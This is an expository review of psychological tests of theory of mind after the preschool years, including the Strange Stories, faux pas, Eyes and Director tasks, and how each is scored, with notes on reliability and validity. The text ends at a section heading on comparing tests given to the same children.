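# Tests of theory of mind after the preschool years: their validity in children and adolescents and their use on AI systems

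## Theory of mind after age five and what a good test must show

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists also call it mindreading or mentalizing. A person uses it when they see a friend waiting outside a locked shop and conclude that the friend thinks the shop opens at nine. The name comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have the ability. Developmental psychologists soon began studying it in young children. Researchers have since studied it in older children, adults and, in the last few years, language models, which are AI systems that produce text.

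*Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes how children progress gradually from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. False beliefs became the standard test case because a child can pass a true-belief test without any notion of belief. If Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, and it is, the child can predict where she will look simply by knowing where the marble is. If Sally's belief is false, the child's answer shows whether the child relied on her belief or on the marble's actual location.

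### The Sally-Anne test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first classic test of this kind in 1983, around a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out playing. The version with Sally and Anne comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's study of autism, *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). The experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket passes.

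The experimenter then asks two control questions: where is the marble really, and where was it in the beginning? A child who gets these wrong has lost track of the story, so their answer about Sally means little. The experimenters also ran a second trial, in which the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, to identify children who merely liked pointing at the box. Of 27 typically developing children, with an average age of four years and five months, 23 passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Every child answered the control questions correctly, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the failures.

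This is a first-order false-belief test, because it concerns one person's mistaken belief about the world. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies of such tests in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. At 30 months, children were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time, worse than if they had guessed between two hiding places. When wrong, they typically named the place where the object really was. Children reached 50 per cent correct at about 44 months, and each further year of age multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94. At that rate, about 75 per cent of answers would be correct at 56 months and roughly 90 per cent at 68 months.

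Researchers still dispute what changes in those years. Wellman and colleagues argued that children acquire a new concept, that people act on a representation of the world which may be wrong. Their main evidence was that easier versions of the task did not remove the age trend. Presenting the move as a trick on the character, for instance, raised scores by about the same amount at every age. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, set out a rival explanation, that children may pass once they can keep two versions of reality in mind and hold back the tempting answer, the object's true location. Consistent with this, Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, found a moderate link between false-belief scores and executive function (the skills of holding information in mind and suppressing impulses) across 102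 studies and 9,994 children. But this correlation cannot show whether executive function helps children to form the concept or only to express it.

Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch (2021), in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, argue that young children can also pass without understanding false belief. A child may reason that Sally did not see the marble being moved, so she does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. With only two hiding places, that leaves the basket, which is the correct answer. Fabricius and colleagues point out that the same reasoning leads children to fail tests in which the character's belief is true. Some experimenters have inferred false-belief understanding even in infants, from where and how long they look. Breil and Böckler (2020), in *The Lens Shapes the View*, note that those results depend heavily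 on the procedure and that a long look may simply be a response to something new.

### Why researchers needed harder tests

Whatever the explanation, most children pass the test by the end of the preschool years. Scores then bunch near the maximum and no longer show who is better at the skill, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. If all thirty children in a class of eight-year-olds score five out of five, researchers can't use the scores to find out which children are best at working out what others think, or whether the children who are better at it have more friends.

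Adding later-acquired concepts to the preschool tests extends their useful age range only a little. The hardest item on one widely used five-step scale is about people who hide what they feel. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, cite results in which half of children between 6 and 7½ passed this item, as did 79 per cent of those between 7½ and 11½. Yeung and colleagues also note that tests designed to compare groups work best when everyone within a group scores alike, whereas ranking individuals requires their scores to differ. For example, the test in the 1985 study sharply separated autistic from other children, but it gave 23 of the 27 typically developing children the same perfect score.

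*Desires and beliefs* (2025), an Italian study of children aged five to eight, follows the psychologist Scott Miller in using "advanced theory of mind" for all the theory-of-mind abilities that develop after children master first-order reasoning. Breil and Böckler reserve the term for complex cases such as irony, metaphor and double deception. In the broad sense, advanced theory of mind usually begins with second-order false belief, the understanding that a person can be mistaken about what another person believes. The Sally-Anne story becomes a second-order test if Sally peeps through the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her. The test question is then where Anne thinks Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, even though Sally now knows the marble is no longer there.

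The age at which children pass second-order stories depends a good deal on how the story is told. According to the review of earlier work in *Desires and beliefs*, children passed the original stories at about seven, but passed a simplified version, with fewer characters and scenes and an extra prompting question, at about five. This two-year difference suggests that at least some of the difficulty of the original stories lies outside the concept being tested.

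### New concepts, or better use of old ones

One view is that children continue to acquire new concepts after age five, as Wellman and colleagues described in preschoolers. These would include beliefs about beliefs and the idea that two people can look at the same thing and interpret it differently. A five-year-old may understand that someone who has not looked inside a box does not know what is in it, but not understand how two people with an equally good view of an ambiguous drawing could reasonably disagree about what it shows. On this concept-acquisition account, a child either has a concept or does not yet have it, and researchers need to find out which concepts children acquire and in what order.

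The alternative is the flexible-use account, on which older children and adults mostly get better at using concepts they already have. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) gives the fullest version of this account and begins with a puzzle about Maxi. He could expect his chocolate to be in the other cupboard, because he might know that his mother likes to keep food there, or the two of them might have agreed on it. Adults agree on one answer only because the story is written to exclude all other possibilities, which ordinary situations don't do.

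Apperly and colleagues propose that mindreading has three steps. To explain why a girl left a party early without saying goodbye, a mindreader first rules out what she could not be thinking, such as thoughts about things she has never heard of. The mindreader then generates a short list of plausible explanations (she is tired, she is hurt, she promised to be home by ten) and selects the one that best suits this girl and this evening. Ten-year-olds have every concept on that list, but some will choose much better than others. Apperly and colleagues attribute the difference largely to social experience, which teaches people what others would find a reasonable interpretation. They even make agreement with other people, including the person in question, the practical standard of good mindreading.

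Some evidence favours this view. *Desires and beliefs* describes a 2011 experiment by Apperly and others in which children aged 6 to 11 reasoned about what characters believed and wanted. The children made more errors and took longer when a belief was false or when a character wanted to avoid something, and adults found the same conditions hardest. Adults certainly have the concept of a false belief, so the extra difficulty must come from using it. Apperly and colleagues add that nobody has yet set out a theory of what the advanced concepts are. Existing tests mostly combine or nest familiar concepts.

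Those who think older children acquire a new concept can reply that the concept is nesting, the understanding that people have beliefs about other people's beliefs. *Desires and beliefs* reviews a study of five- and six-year-olds in which only 17 per cent answered the second-order questions correctly. Most of the wrong answers were those a child would give by reasoning only about the first person's belief. These children may lack the concept, but they could equally have it and fail to apply it when the task demands too much of them. The error pattern does not show which explanation is right.

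The accounts disagree more clearly about why children of the same age differ. Hughes and Devine, in *Individual Differences in Theory of Mind from Preschool to Adolescence*, contrast two explanations, "developmental lag" and "genuine variation". If the differences are only a lag, slow children catch up, much as late walkers do, and early scores should be poor predictors of later ones. If the variation is genuine, children who find mindreading hard at four should tend to find it harder than their peers do at ten, even though the tests have changed.

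Longitudinal data favour genuine variation over a simple lag, though not decisively. Apperly and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Devine of 76 longitudinal studies, in which children's theory-of-mind scores at one age correlated at 0.40 with their scores at a later age. A simple lag would produce less stability than this. But if children keep acquiring new concepts until adolescence, those who acquire each one early would also keep their rank, even if children did not differ in flexibility. Hughes and Devine see no clear tension between the two accounts, because the lag account makes no predictions about how children use what they know.

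### Two kinds of test

The disagreement affects how researchers should build tests. To chart concepts, a researcher needs one good task for each concept, ordered from early to late, and counts how far up the list a child gets. To measure flexible use, the researcher needs many different situations that call for the same concept, and counts how many the child can handle. Apperly and colleagues complain that researchers treat these two scores as interchangeable. Their testable but so far unconfirmed prediction is that the number of situations will predict later mindreading and social ability better than the number of concepts will.

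If a child gets three of five false-belief stories right, the score is hard to interpret on a strict concept-acquisition account. The child either has the concept or lacks it, so either the failures or the successes must be accidental. Yeung and colleagues point out that if such variation were only measurement error, it should not be associated with anything that matters. Yet Hughes and Devine describe a study in which theory-of-mind scores at age six predicted teachers' ratings of social competence at age ten. On the flexible-use account, a score of three out of five measures how widely the child can apply the concept.

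The flexible-use account makes answers harder to score. If several interpretations of a scene can be reasonable, someone has to decide which one to count as correct. Apperly and colleagues observe that researchers have relied on their own judgement, the majority view of a reference sample, or a mixture of the two.

### Reliability

Every test score is affected both by what the researcher wants to measure and by chance factors such as luck, mood or a misheard word. Reliability is the degree to which scores are consistent despite these factors, and Yeung and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. Internal consistency is agreement among the items of one test, so children who do well on one story should tend to do well on the others. Test-retest reliability is agreement between occasions, so children who score highest the first time should score near the top again two weeks later. Inter-rater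 reliability is agreement between scorers, which matters when children answer in their own words. If one scorer gives full marks to "she said it to be nice" and another gives none, the score depends partly on who marked it.

Researchers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, for a test with k items whose average correlation with one another is r,

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

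If each item is scaled to have a variance of 1, the sum of the k items has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. If the items correlate only because they share one common source, that source contributes k²r of this variance. Alpha is k²r divided by the total variance, which is the share of the variation in total scores that comes from whatever the items have in common.

Suppose the average correlation between items is a modest 0.20. Five items then give a reliability of 1.0 / 1.8, or about 0.56, and ten items give 2.0 / 2.8, or about 0.71. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value, so a test made of stories like these needs ten of them to reach it. Reliability rises with more items because the errors on individual items partly cancel out, while the part the items have in common adds up. Many tests for children are short because children tire, and this makes the tests less reliable.

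Unreliable tests also make real relationships look weaker. The expected observed correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.60 and each is measured with a reliability of 0.56, the observed correlation will be about 0.34. A weak correlation between two theory-of-mind tests may therefore mean that they measure different abilities, or just that both are unreliable.

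Alpha is also a poor measure of the quality of a test that charts the order in which children acquire concepts. Suppose 90 per cent of children pass an easy item, 20 per cent pass a hard one, and every child who passes the hard item also passes the easy one. The items form a perfect developmental sequence, but the correlation between them is only 0.17. Low internal consistency counts heavily against a set of equally difficult stories about one concept, but much less against an ordered scale. Researchers who build such scales check the ordering itself.

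### Validity and latent factors

A test can be highly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure, called the construct. No single number can establish this, so researchers rely on several kinds of evidence.

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, preferably ones in a different format, as when a test using written stories agrees with one using silent film clips. It has discriminant validity if it does not merely measure some other ability. If a story test correlates at 0.30 with another theory of mind test and at 0.60 with vocabulary, it is probably mostly a language test. This is a constant concern with theory of mind tests because nearly all of them use words and most demand a lot of memory.

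Criterion validity concerns outcomes beyond the test, such as whether high scorers get on better with classmates. Hughes and Devine warn against expecting too strong a link between scores and such outcomes. A child can use insight into other minds to comfort a friend or to deceive one, and people often get through social situations on habit and familiar scripts without thinking about anyone's beliefs. A modest correlation with popularity is about what a valid test should produce, so it is difficult to tell a valid test from a mediocre one on this evidence alone.

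When researchers have many items or several tests, they often look for a latent factor, an unobserved variable that they infer from the correlations between scores. If children who do well on one false-belief task tend to do well on the others, a single factor may be enough to account for the correlations, and Apperly and colleagues report that it is for batteries of false-belief tasks given to young children. They caution that a single factor implies a common source of variation in the scores, but that several distinct mental processes could still underlie it. Researchers also can't identify the source from the correlations alone. Five stories that an experimenter reads aloud might share a factor because all five require mindreading, or because all five require a child to follow a long spoken story, and only a separate measure of language or memory can help to distinguish these explanations.

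## The main tests and how they are scored

In some tests for older children, the child explains in their own words why a character did something, and an adult marks the explanation. In others, the child chooses a word, a place or an object, and the answer is right or wrong. *What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019), a review of tests for psychiatric and neurological patients, also sorts tests by whether they involve cognitive states (beliefs, knowledge and intentions) or affective ones (emotions). Many of the tests below involve both.

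### Second-order false-belief stories

*John thinks that Mary thinks that…* (Perner & Wimmer, 1985) used stories written for children aged five to ten. The best known is about an ice cream van. John and Mary see the van in the park, but Mary has no money. The ice cream man tells her he will be there all afternoon, so she goes home to get some. After she leaves, he tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he passes Mary's house and tells her too, but John doesn't know this. When John later calls at the house, Mary's mother says that she has gone to buy an ice cream. The experimenter asks where John thinks Mary has gone.

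The right answer is the park. Mary has gone to the church because she knows the van is there, but John doesn't know that she knows. A child who answers "the church" has either named the place where Mary really is or thought only about what Mary believes. With only two places to choose from, a child who guesses will be right half the time, so experimenters usually ask for a reason as well.

Children have a lot to remember in the story, and the control questions check that they have followed it. In Baron-Cohen's 1989 version, the experimenter asks whether Mary knows that the van is at the church and whether John knows that the ice cream man has talked to her. The experimenter also asks where Mary really went and where the van was at the beginning.

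Kate Sullivan and others wrote the simpler birthday puppy story in 1994. A mother has hidden a puppy for her son Peter's birthday but tells him his present is a toy. Peter finds the puppy without his mother noticing. His grandmother then telephones and asks the mother what Peter thinks he is getting. The child taking the test has to predict the mother's reply, and the correct answer is "a toy".

Researchers score these stories in different ways. *Revisiting the Strange Stories* (White, Hill and colleagues, 2009) included both stories in a larger set of tests for children aged 7 to 12. Children had to pass the control questions. A correct prediction earned one point, and the reason for it earned up to one more. In the Sally-Anne test, "because she doesn't know it's in the box" earned a full point, while "because she left it in the basket" earned half a point because it is true but doesn't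 mention what Sally thinks. White and colleagues added these points to detect lucky guesses and spread out the scores. *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, a 2026 study of Chinese families, used stricter scoring, with one point per story only if the child answered every question correctly, including the control question.

The ice cream and puppy stories are most useful between about five and seven years of age. In a pilot study by White and colleagues of 41 non-autistic children aged 7 to 11, 90 per cent passed the ice cream story and 97 per cent passed the puppy story. So many children pass at those ages that the stories barely distinguish between them, as is also true of the Sally-Anne test at age six.

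### The Strange Stories

Francesca Happé published the Strange Stories in 1994 as a harder test for autistic people who could pass false-belief tests. In each of the 24 short stories, a character says something that is not literally true, and the participant has to explain why. *Age-Related Changes in Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood* (Wang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve kinds of situation: lie, white lie, joke, pretence, misunderstanding, persuasion, appearance and reality, figure of speech, sarcasm, forgetting, double bluff and contrary emotions. In one of the sarcasm stories, a girl does not thank her mother for cooking her favourite meal, and the mother remarks on how polite she is.

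After each story, Happé asked whether what the character said was true and why the character said it. The first question checks comprehension, and the second tests theory of mind. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes the original scoring, in which each explanation was marked right or wrong and the main result was the number of correct explanations that referred to a mental state. Most researchers now give each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points.

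Few studies of children use all 24 stories. Wang and colleagues used 12, White and colleagues used 8, and Devine, Byrne and Kovatchev (2025), in *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic*, used 5, so the maximum scores were 24, 16 and 10. The selections also differ in content. Nawaz, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *What does the Strange Stories test measure?*, identify misunderstanding, persuasion, white lies and double bluff as the four most used kinds of story. A score of 60 per cent on a set with jokes and pretence is therefore not necessarily as good as 60 per cent on double bluffs and persuasion.

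The way researchers present the stories also changes the demands on the child. In the pilot study by White and colleagues, the experimenter read a story aloud from a card and turned the card over before asking the question, so the child had to remember the details. Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, left the story and an illustration in view to remove this burden. Devine and colleagues tested whole classes at once, with a researcher reading the stories aloud and the children answering on computers. This saves a lot of time but favours children who find writing easy.

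*A Clinical Assessment Tool for Advanced Theory of Mind Performance* (O'Hare, Bremner and colleagues, 2009) reports scores from 140 typically developing children aged 5 to 12, collected so that clinicians could compare a child with others. Scores differed by age. The youngest children earned a third of the available points but found persuasion too hard. The test is easy for most adults. In White and colleagues' pilot study, 85 per cent of non-autistic adults scored at least 12 out of 16 on eight stories that earlier researchers had chosen as the hardest.

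#### Control stories

A child might fail a Strange Story because of trouble combining information from different sentences rather than trouble with mindreading. Happé therefore included six control stories about physical events, but they were easier than the test stories and all her participants scored at ceiling, so they could not rule out a general problem with comprehension. A later set, written for a brain-imaging study of adults, was too hard when White and colleagues gave it to children. In one of these stories, a rich man buys a car in instalments because the dealer charges 5 per cent interest and his bank pays him 8 per cent. Few eight-year-olds know enough about loans to explain why he does this.

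White and colleagues replaced the four hardest physical stories and wrote two new sets, matching all of them for difficulty with the mental-state stories. Typically developing children then averaged 11 or 12 points out of 16 on every set of stories. In one story about people, a fairground sign bans anyone under five feet from the rollercoaster, and the child has to explain why only the taller of two friends rides it. Other sets concern animals, such as penguins that keep changing places in a huddle, and natural events, such as the weather. A final set consists of unconnected sentences, and the child only has to recall a fact from one of them. If a child does well on all of these sets but badly on the mental-state stories, poor comprehension is probably not the reason.

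### Scoring a double bluff

In one of Happé's double-bluff stories, the Red army captures a soldier from the Blue army and wants to know where the Blue army's tanks are. They must be either by the sea or in the mountains. His captors are sure that he will lie to protect his army. The tanks are really in the mountains, and when the captors ask him, he says they are in the mountains. The test-taker is then asked why the prisoner said that.

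He told the truth because he expected them not to believe it. To explain this, the child must work out what the prisoner thinks his captors think about his intentions. TEDS's *ToM Stories*, a scoring sheet from the Twins Early Development Study in Britain, includes real answers at each level:

| Points | What the answer must contain | A child's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The captors will not believe him and will look in the other place, or the child recognises a double bluff | "Because they'll think he's lying so they go to the sea" (age 15) |
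| 1 | Only the result he wants, such as saving the tanks, or a simple attempt to mislead | "Because he wanted to save his people" (age 9) |
| 0 | A motive that misses the double bluff, or something that contradicts the story | "he wanted to lie and he accidentally told the truth" (age 11) |

The fifteen-year-old at first said only that the prisoner was bluffing, and gave the fuller answer when the tester asked for more. TEDS testers may ask for clarification but may not suggest an answer. The nine-year-old's answer is true, but it would be just as true if the prisoner had lied, so it does not show whether the child noticed anything unusual. The eleven-year-old mentions wanting and lying but still scores zero, because mental-state words alone do not earn points. TEDS has a separate code for answers that give a character the wrong mental state.

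The one-point category covers very different answers. A ten-year-old in the TEDS examples correctly said that the captors would go to the wrong place. When the tester asked why, she answered that the prisoner had told them the wrong place. She had either misremembered the story as one about an ordinary lie or changed it into one. She received one point, the same as the nine-year-old, who may have understood the bluff but not spelled it out.

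Scoring rules also differ between research groups. In another story, Simon always lies. He tells his brother Jim that a missing ping-pong paddle is under the bed, and the child has to explain why Jim will look in the cupboard. If a child says, "Because Simon's a big liar," TEDS gives two points, as it does for any reference to Simon being a liar. White and colleagues give one point and reserve two for children who say that Jim knows Simon lies. The stricter rule makes sense because the question is about Jim's reasoning, but most listeners would take Jim's knowledge for granted. Over five stories, a few differences like this could change a child's total considerably.

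Within a single study, scorers tend to agree. Hao and Liu had a second person mark a fifth of their participants' answers and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.85 for the double bluff and at least 0.81 for every other story. A child's score therefore probably didn't depend much on who marked it, but two laboratories with different scoring rules might still give the same child different scores.

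Some researchers have replaced the written stories with films. *Measuring Theory of Mind* contains scripts for one such version. In its double bluff scene, a policeman outside a pub asks a man where his friend is, and the man truthfully says that his friend is inside, hoping the policeman won't believe him. The scoring rules for the sarcasm items accept the single word "sarcasm" as a full answer, so a participant who knows the word can get two points without explaining anything. A participant who understands the remark but doesn't know the word has to describe it well enough to satisfy the scorer.

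### The faux pas test

A faux pas happens when someone says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. To recognise one, a child has to understand both what the speaker did not know and how the listener would feel. The *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999) has ten stories that contain a faux pas and ten similar ones that do not. The researchers first gave it to typically developing children aged seven, nine and eleven, and to children with Asperger syndrome, a form of autism without language delay. An adult version also has ten faux pas stories and ten control stories.

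In one story, Kim helps her mother make an apple pie for her uncle and tells him that she made it just for him. He replies that it looks lovely and that he loves pies, except for apple. The experimenter then asks four questions:

- Did someone say something that they should not have said? (Yes.)
- What was it? (That he doesn't like apple pie.)
- What kind of pie had Kim made? (Apple.)
- Did Uncle Tom know that it was an apple pie? (No.)

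The third question checks whether the child followed the story. The fourth checks whether the child understands that the remark came from ignorance, not spite. A child who thinks the uncle knew about the apples and wanted to be rude has noticed that the remark was bad but misunderstood why he made it.

The child gets one point for the story only if all four answers are correct. A child is therefore unlikely to earn the point by guessing, but can lose it through one small lapse. If a child has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right, and the questions are independent, the chance of getting all four right is about 66 per cent. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also let researchers score the questions separately, to show where a child is having trouble.

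The control stories detect children who have learned to say "yes" to the first question. In the control version of the pie story, the neighbour says that he especially likes fruit pies, and Kate has made a fruit pie. The child should say that nobody said anything wrong and then answer the comprehension and belief questions correctly. Some of these questions are carelessly written. One control story is about a poetry competition, but the comprehension question asks who won the story competition. In another, Simon gives Robert a toy car, but the belief question asks whether Simon knew that Robert had given it to him. Another question asks whether Mary knew that Jane had not heard the results, although the story doesn't establish whether Jane had heard them. Baron-Cohen and colleagues print no answer key and advise scorers to "use common sense". Under all-or-nothing scoring, a child can lose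 the point because of a single confusing question.

Wang and colleagues used a shorter version that Robin Banerjee and Dawn Watling had developed in 2005. It has two stories, each with six questions that have two possible answers, so a child who guesses every answer has a 1.6 per cent chance of earning the point for a story. The additional questions ask how the insulted character feels and whether the speaker meant to upset them. In both the Australian and Chinese groups, more than 96 per cent of answers about feelings were correct. The questions about the speaker's intention and ignorance, which concern the speaker's mind most directly, were the hardest, so a child's total on this version depends mostly on them.

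### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

Simon Baron-Cohen and others devised the Eyes Test for adults in 1997 and revised it in 2001. The participant sees a photograph of only the area around a person's eyes and chooses the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The revised version has 36 photographs with four words each. The child version, also from 2001, has 28 photographs and easier words. In the adult practice item, the choices are jealous, panicked (correct), arrogant and hateful. In the child practice item, they are jealous, scared (correct), relaxed and hate.

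Each correct choice earns one point, so scores on the child version range from 0 to 28. A child who guesses on every item will average about 7 and score 12 or more about 3% of the time. A score of 9 or 10 is therefore weak evidence that a young child understood the task at all. Wang and colleagues gave the test to children as young as five and a half.

Nobody recorded what the people in the photographs felt when the pictures were taken, so the right answer is what most people see in the picture. For the revised adult version, the researchers proposed a target word for each picture and kept the item if at least five of eight judges chose that word and no more than two chose any one of the other words. This scoring fits the view, described earlier, that agreement with other people is the practical standard of good mindreading. But it also means that a participant can lose a point for an interpretation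 that two of the eight judges shared.

The Eyes Test has no story, so it has no memory or comprehension questions. As a control in the revised adult version, the researchers asked some participants whether the person in each photograph was a man or a woman. This can reveal a problem with seeing faces but not with knowing the words. A child who does not know a word may fail the item for that reason alone, so Wang and colleagues gave a separate vocabulary test.

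### The Frith-Happé triangles

Frances Abell, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith introduced these short silent animations in 2000. They took the idea from Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed in 1944 that people readily describe moving geometric shapes as if they had intentions. Participants watch a large red triangle and a small blue one move around the screen and describe what is happening. In one animation, the small triangle stays inside an enclosure while the large one nudges it towards the opening. The small one eventually goes out, and the two move around together. Most adults describe a parent coaxing a reluctant child outside.

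The original set also includes comparison animations in which the triangles drift at random or interact in simple ways, such as chasing or fighting. A good description of these should mention few or no mental states. They show whether a participant attributes thoughts to anything that moves, and whether a participant who says little about the coaxing animation also struggles to describe a chase.

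Scorers usually rate each description in two ways. The intentionality scale runs from 0 to 5 according to how far the description treats the triangles as having minds:

| Score | Kind of description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement without purpose | "They're floating around" |
| 1 | Deliberate action by one triangle | "The blue one is skating" |
| 2 | Deliberate action together | "They're dancing" |
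| 3 | Action in response to what the other does | "The red one is chasing the blue one" |
| 4 | Action in response to the other's mental state | "The red one is comforting the blue one because it's scared" |
| 5 | Action meant to change the other's mental state | "The red one is persuading the blue one to go out" |

Appropriateness, usually scored from 0 to 2, measures how well the description matches the story the animators intended. Suppose a participant says that the blue triangle is tricking the red one into leaving, but the animators intended a different story. The description would score 5 for intentionality, because it relies heavily on mental states, and possibly 0 for appropriateness.

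Devine and colleagues showed three of these animations, involving sneaking, pretending and tricking, to children aged 8 to 13. They added the intentionality and appropriateness ratings for a maximum of 7 points per animation, 5 of them for intentionality. An elaborate but wrong description can therefore earn more points than a plain one that is partly right. The scorers agreed less about appropriateness (coefficients of 0.74 to 0.76) than about intentionality (0.82 to 0.99).

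### Silent Films

*Silent Films and Strange Stories* (Devine and Hughes, 2013) introduced a film counterpart to Happé's stories for children aged 8 to 13, because few suitable tests existed for that age group. Children watch short clips from *Safety Last*, a 1923 comedy starring Harold Lloyd, and explain why a character acted in a certain way. The clips show deception, misunderstanding and false belief.

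Veneruso, Del Sette and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind impairment in childhood narcolepsy type 1*, used five clips averaging about 25 seconds. In one, two men hide inside coats hanging on a wall when a woman knocks at the door. She comes in, sees nobody and leaves. In another, a delivery man is carrying a man who looks like a shop dummy. The man sneezes, and the delivery man runs away in terror because he believed he was carrying a dummy. A child would have to mention that belief to explain the scene fully, and an answer such as "because it sneezed" leaves it out.

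Scorers give 2 points for an accurate explanation in terms of mental states, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for an irrelevant or wrong one, much as for the Strange Stories. The clips have no spoken dialogue, so children who find long stories hard to follow should be at less of a disadvantage, though they still have to explain their answers in words. Veneruso and colleagues included three physical control stories for the Strange Stories but no equivalent control clips for the films, so a low score on the films could also reflect difficulty following a fast visual scene.

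### Ambiguous pictures

Interpretive tests check whether a child understands that two people can see the same thing and reasonably interpret it differently. Christopher Lalonde and Michael Chandler published one of the best-known versions in 2002. Wang and colleagues used it with children aged 5 to 11.

The child first sees a complete drawing of a ship arriving too late to save a drowning witch. The experimenter then covers it, leaving a small window that shows only the tip of the ship and the point of the witch's hat, which look like two triangles. A cartoon character called Tim, who has never seen the full drawing, comes out of a house, and the experimenter asks the child what Tim thinks the picture is. The experimenter then asks the same question about Jane, who has not seen the full drawing either. The experimenter repeats the procedure with a picture of an elephant and a grapefruit.

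A child who says that Tim sees a ship makes a reality error, because the child attributes their own knowledge to Tim. Saying that Tim sees a sail is a contamination error, because the answer still uses part of that knowledge. To score a point for a picture, the child must avoid both errors and give the two characters different interpretations, such as a cliff and a tree for Tim and a bird's wing and a roof for Jane. With two pictures, the total is 0, 1 or 2.

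The requirement for different answers is questionable. Two people who look at a pair of triangles might well both think of mountains, and a child who says so has not misunderstood anything. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the 22 oldest Australian children made an average of only 0.09 reality or contamination errors across four questions. Yet they gave both characters the same interpretation for about one of the two pictures on average, and 32 per cent scored zero. Some may have thought that everyone would see the same thing, while others may not have realised that the experimenter wanted two different answers. The score does not distinguish between the two groups.

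### The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition

Isabel Dziobek and colleagues published the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) in 2006. They designed it for adults, and researchers have since used it with adolescents. Participants watch a film of about 15 minutes in which four people spend an evening together. The experimenter pauses the film about 45 times to ask what a character is thinking, feeling or intending. In one scene, Cliff has been telling Sandra about his holiday in Sweden when Michael arrives and starts to dominate the conversation. Sandra glances at Cliff and then asks Michael whether he has ever been to Sweden. The participant has to work out that she asks this because she wants to bring Cliff back into the conversation.

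In the multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and three kinds of wrong answer. A participant who reads too much into the situation might answer that Sandra wants to humiliate Michael, and one who reads too little into it might answer that she is curious about his travels. The third kind of wrong answer doesn't refer to her mental state at all. Researchers count the correct answers and can also see from the errors whether a person tends to over-interpret or under-interpret other people. They include a few control questions about non-social details to check that the participant is following the film. Eddy considers the MASC one of the better tests for resembling everyday situations, where people have to combine words, tone of voice and facial expression. It also requires long concentration.

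### The Director task

In the Director task, participants must use another person's perspective to act correctly, but they don't have to describe it. Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced the best-known version for adults in 2000. The participant and another person, the director, sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments have a back panel that hides their contents from the director but not from the participant. The director tells the participant which objects to move.

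Suppose there are three candles of different sizes, and the smallest is in a compartment that the director cannot see into. The director asks for the small candle. The participant should move the middle-sized one, because it is the smaller of the two that the director can see. A participant who reaches for the smallest candle has interpreted the instruction from their own point of view. Researchers count these errors, and some also measure how long correct responses take or track where the participant looks first.

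Iroise Dumontheil, Ian Apperly and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore published a computer version in 2010 and used it with people aged 7 to 27. Their control condition has the same shelves and instructions but no director. Participants follow a rule to ignore objects in compartments with a grey background. Following this rule takes similar attention, memory and self-control, so any extra errors with a director should come from having to take the director's view into account. Other trials, in which both people can see all the relevant objects, check that participants can follow ordinary instructions.

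### The tests compared

In the table, the last column lists abilities that each procedure calls on in addition to mindreading.

| Test | Stimulus | Response | Mental states targeted | Other skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order false-belief stories | Spoken story, often with pictures or props | Name a place or object, usually with a reason | A belief about another person's belief | Memory for a sequence of events, grammar of nested sentences |
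| Strange Stories | Short written or spoken stories | Explanation in the child's own words | Beliefs, intentions and feelings behind untrue remarks | Vocabulary, comprehension, ability to express an explanation |
| Faux pas test | Spoken stories | Yes-or-no and short answers | A speaker's ignorance and intention, a listener's feelings | Memory, comprehension, knowledge of social rules |
| Eyes Test | Photographs of eyes | Choice of one word from four | Mostly emotions, some thoughts and attitudes | Vocabulary, perception of faces |
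| Frith-Happé triangles | Silent animations | Description in the child's own words | Intentions, including attempts to influence another mind | Visual attention, ability to describe events |
| Silent Films | Clips from a silent comedy | Written or spoken explanation | False beliefs, deception, misunderstanding | Visual attention, ability to express an explanation |
| Ambiguous pictures | Partly covered drawings | Say what each character thinks it is | Different interpretations of the same thing | Imagination, holding back knowledge of the full picture |
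| MASC | Film with dialogue | Choice of one answer from four | Beliefs, intentions and emotions | Sustained attention, language, perception of faces and voices |
| Director task | Shelves of objects and spoken instructions | Move or select an object | What another person can see and therefore means | Attention, working memory, suppression of a tempting response |

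## Studies that give the same children several tests

Researchers have to give the same children several advanced tests, such as the Strange Stories, the faux pas test and the Eyes Test, to find out whether the tests measure one ability. Scores on the Strange Stories and the Silent Films fit a single ability fairly well, but when researchers use a wider mix of tests, the correlations between them are often close to zero.

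### Strange Stories and Silent Films

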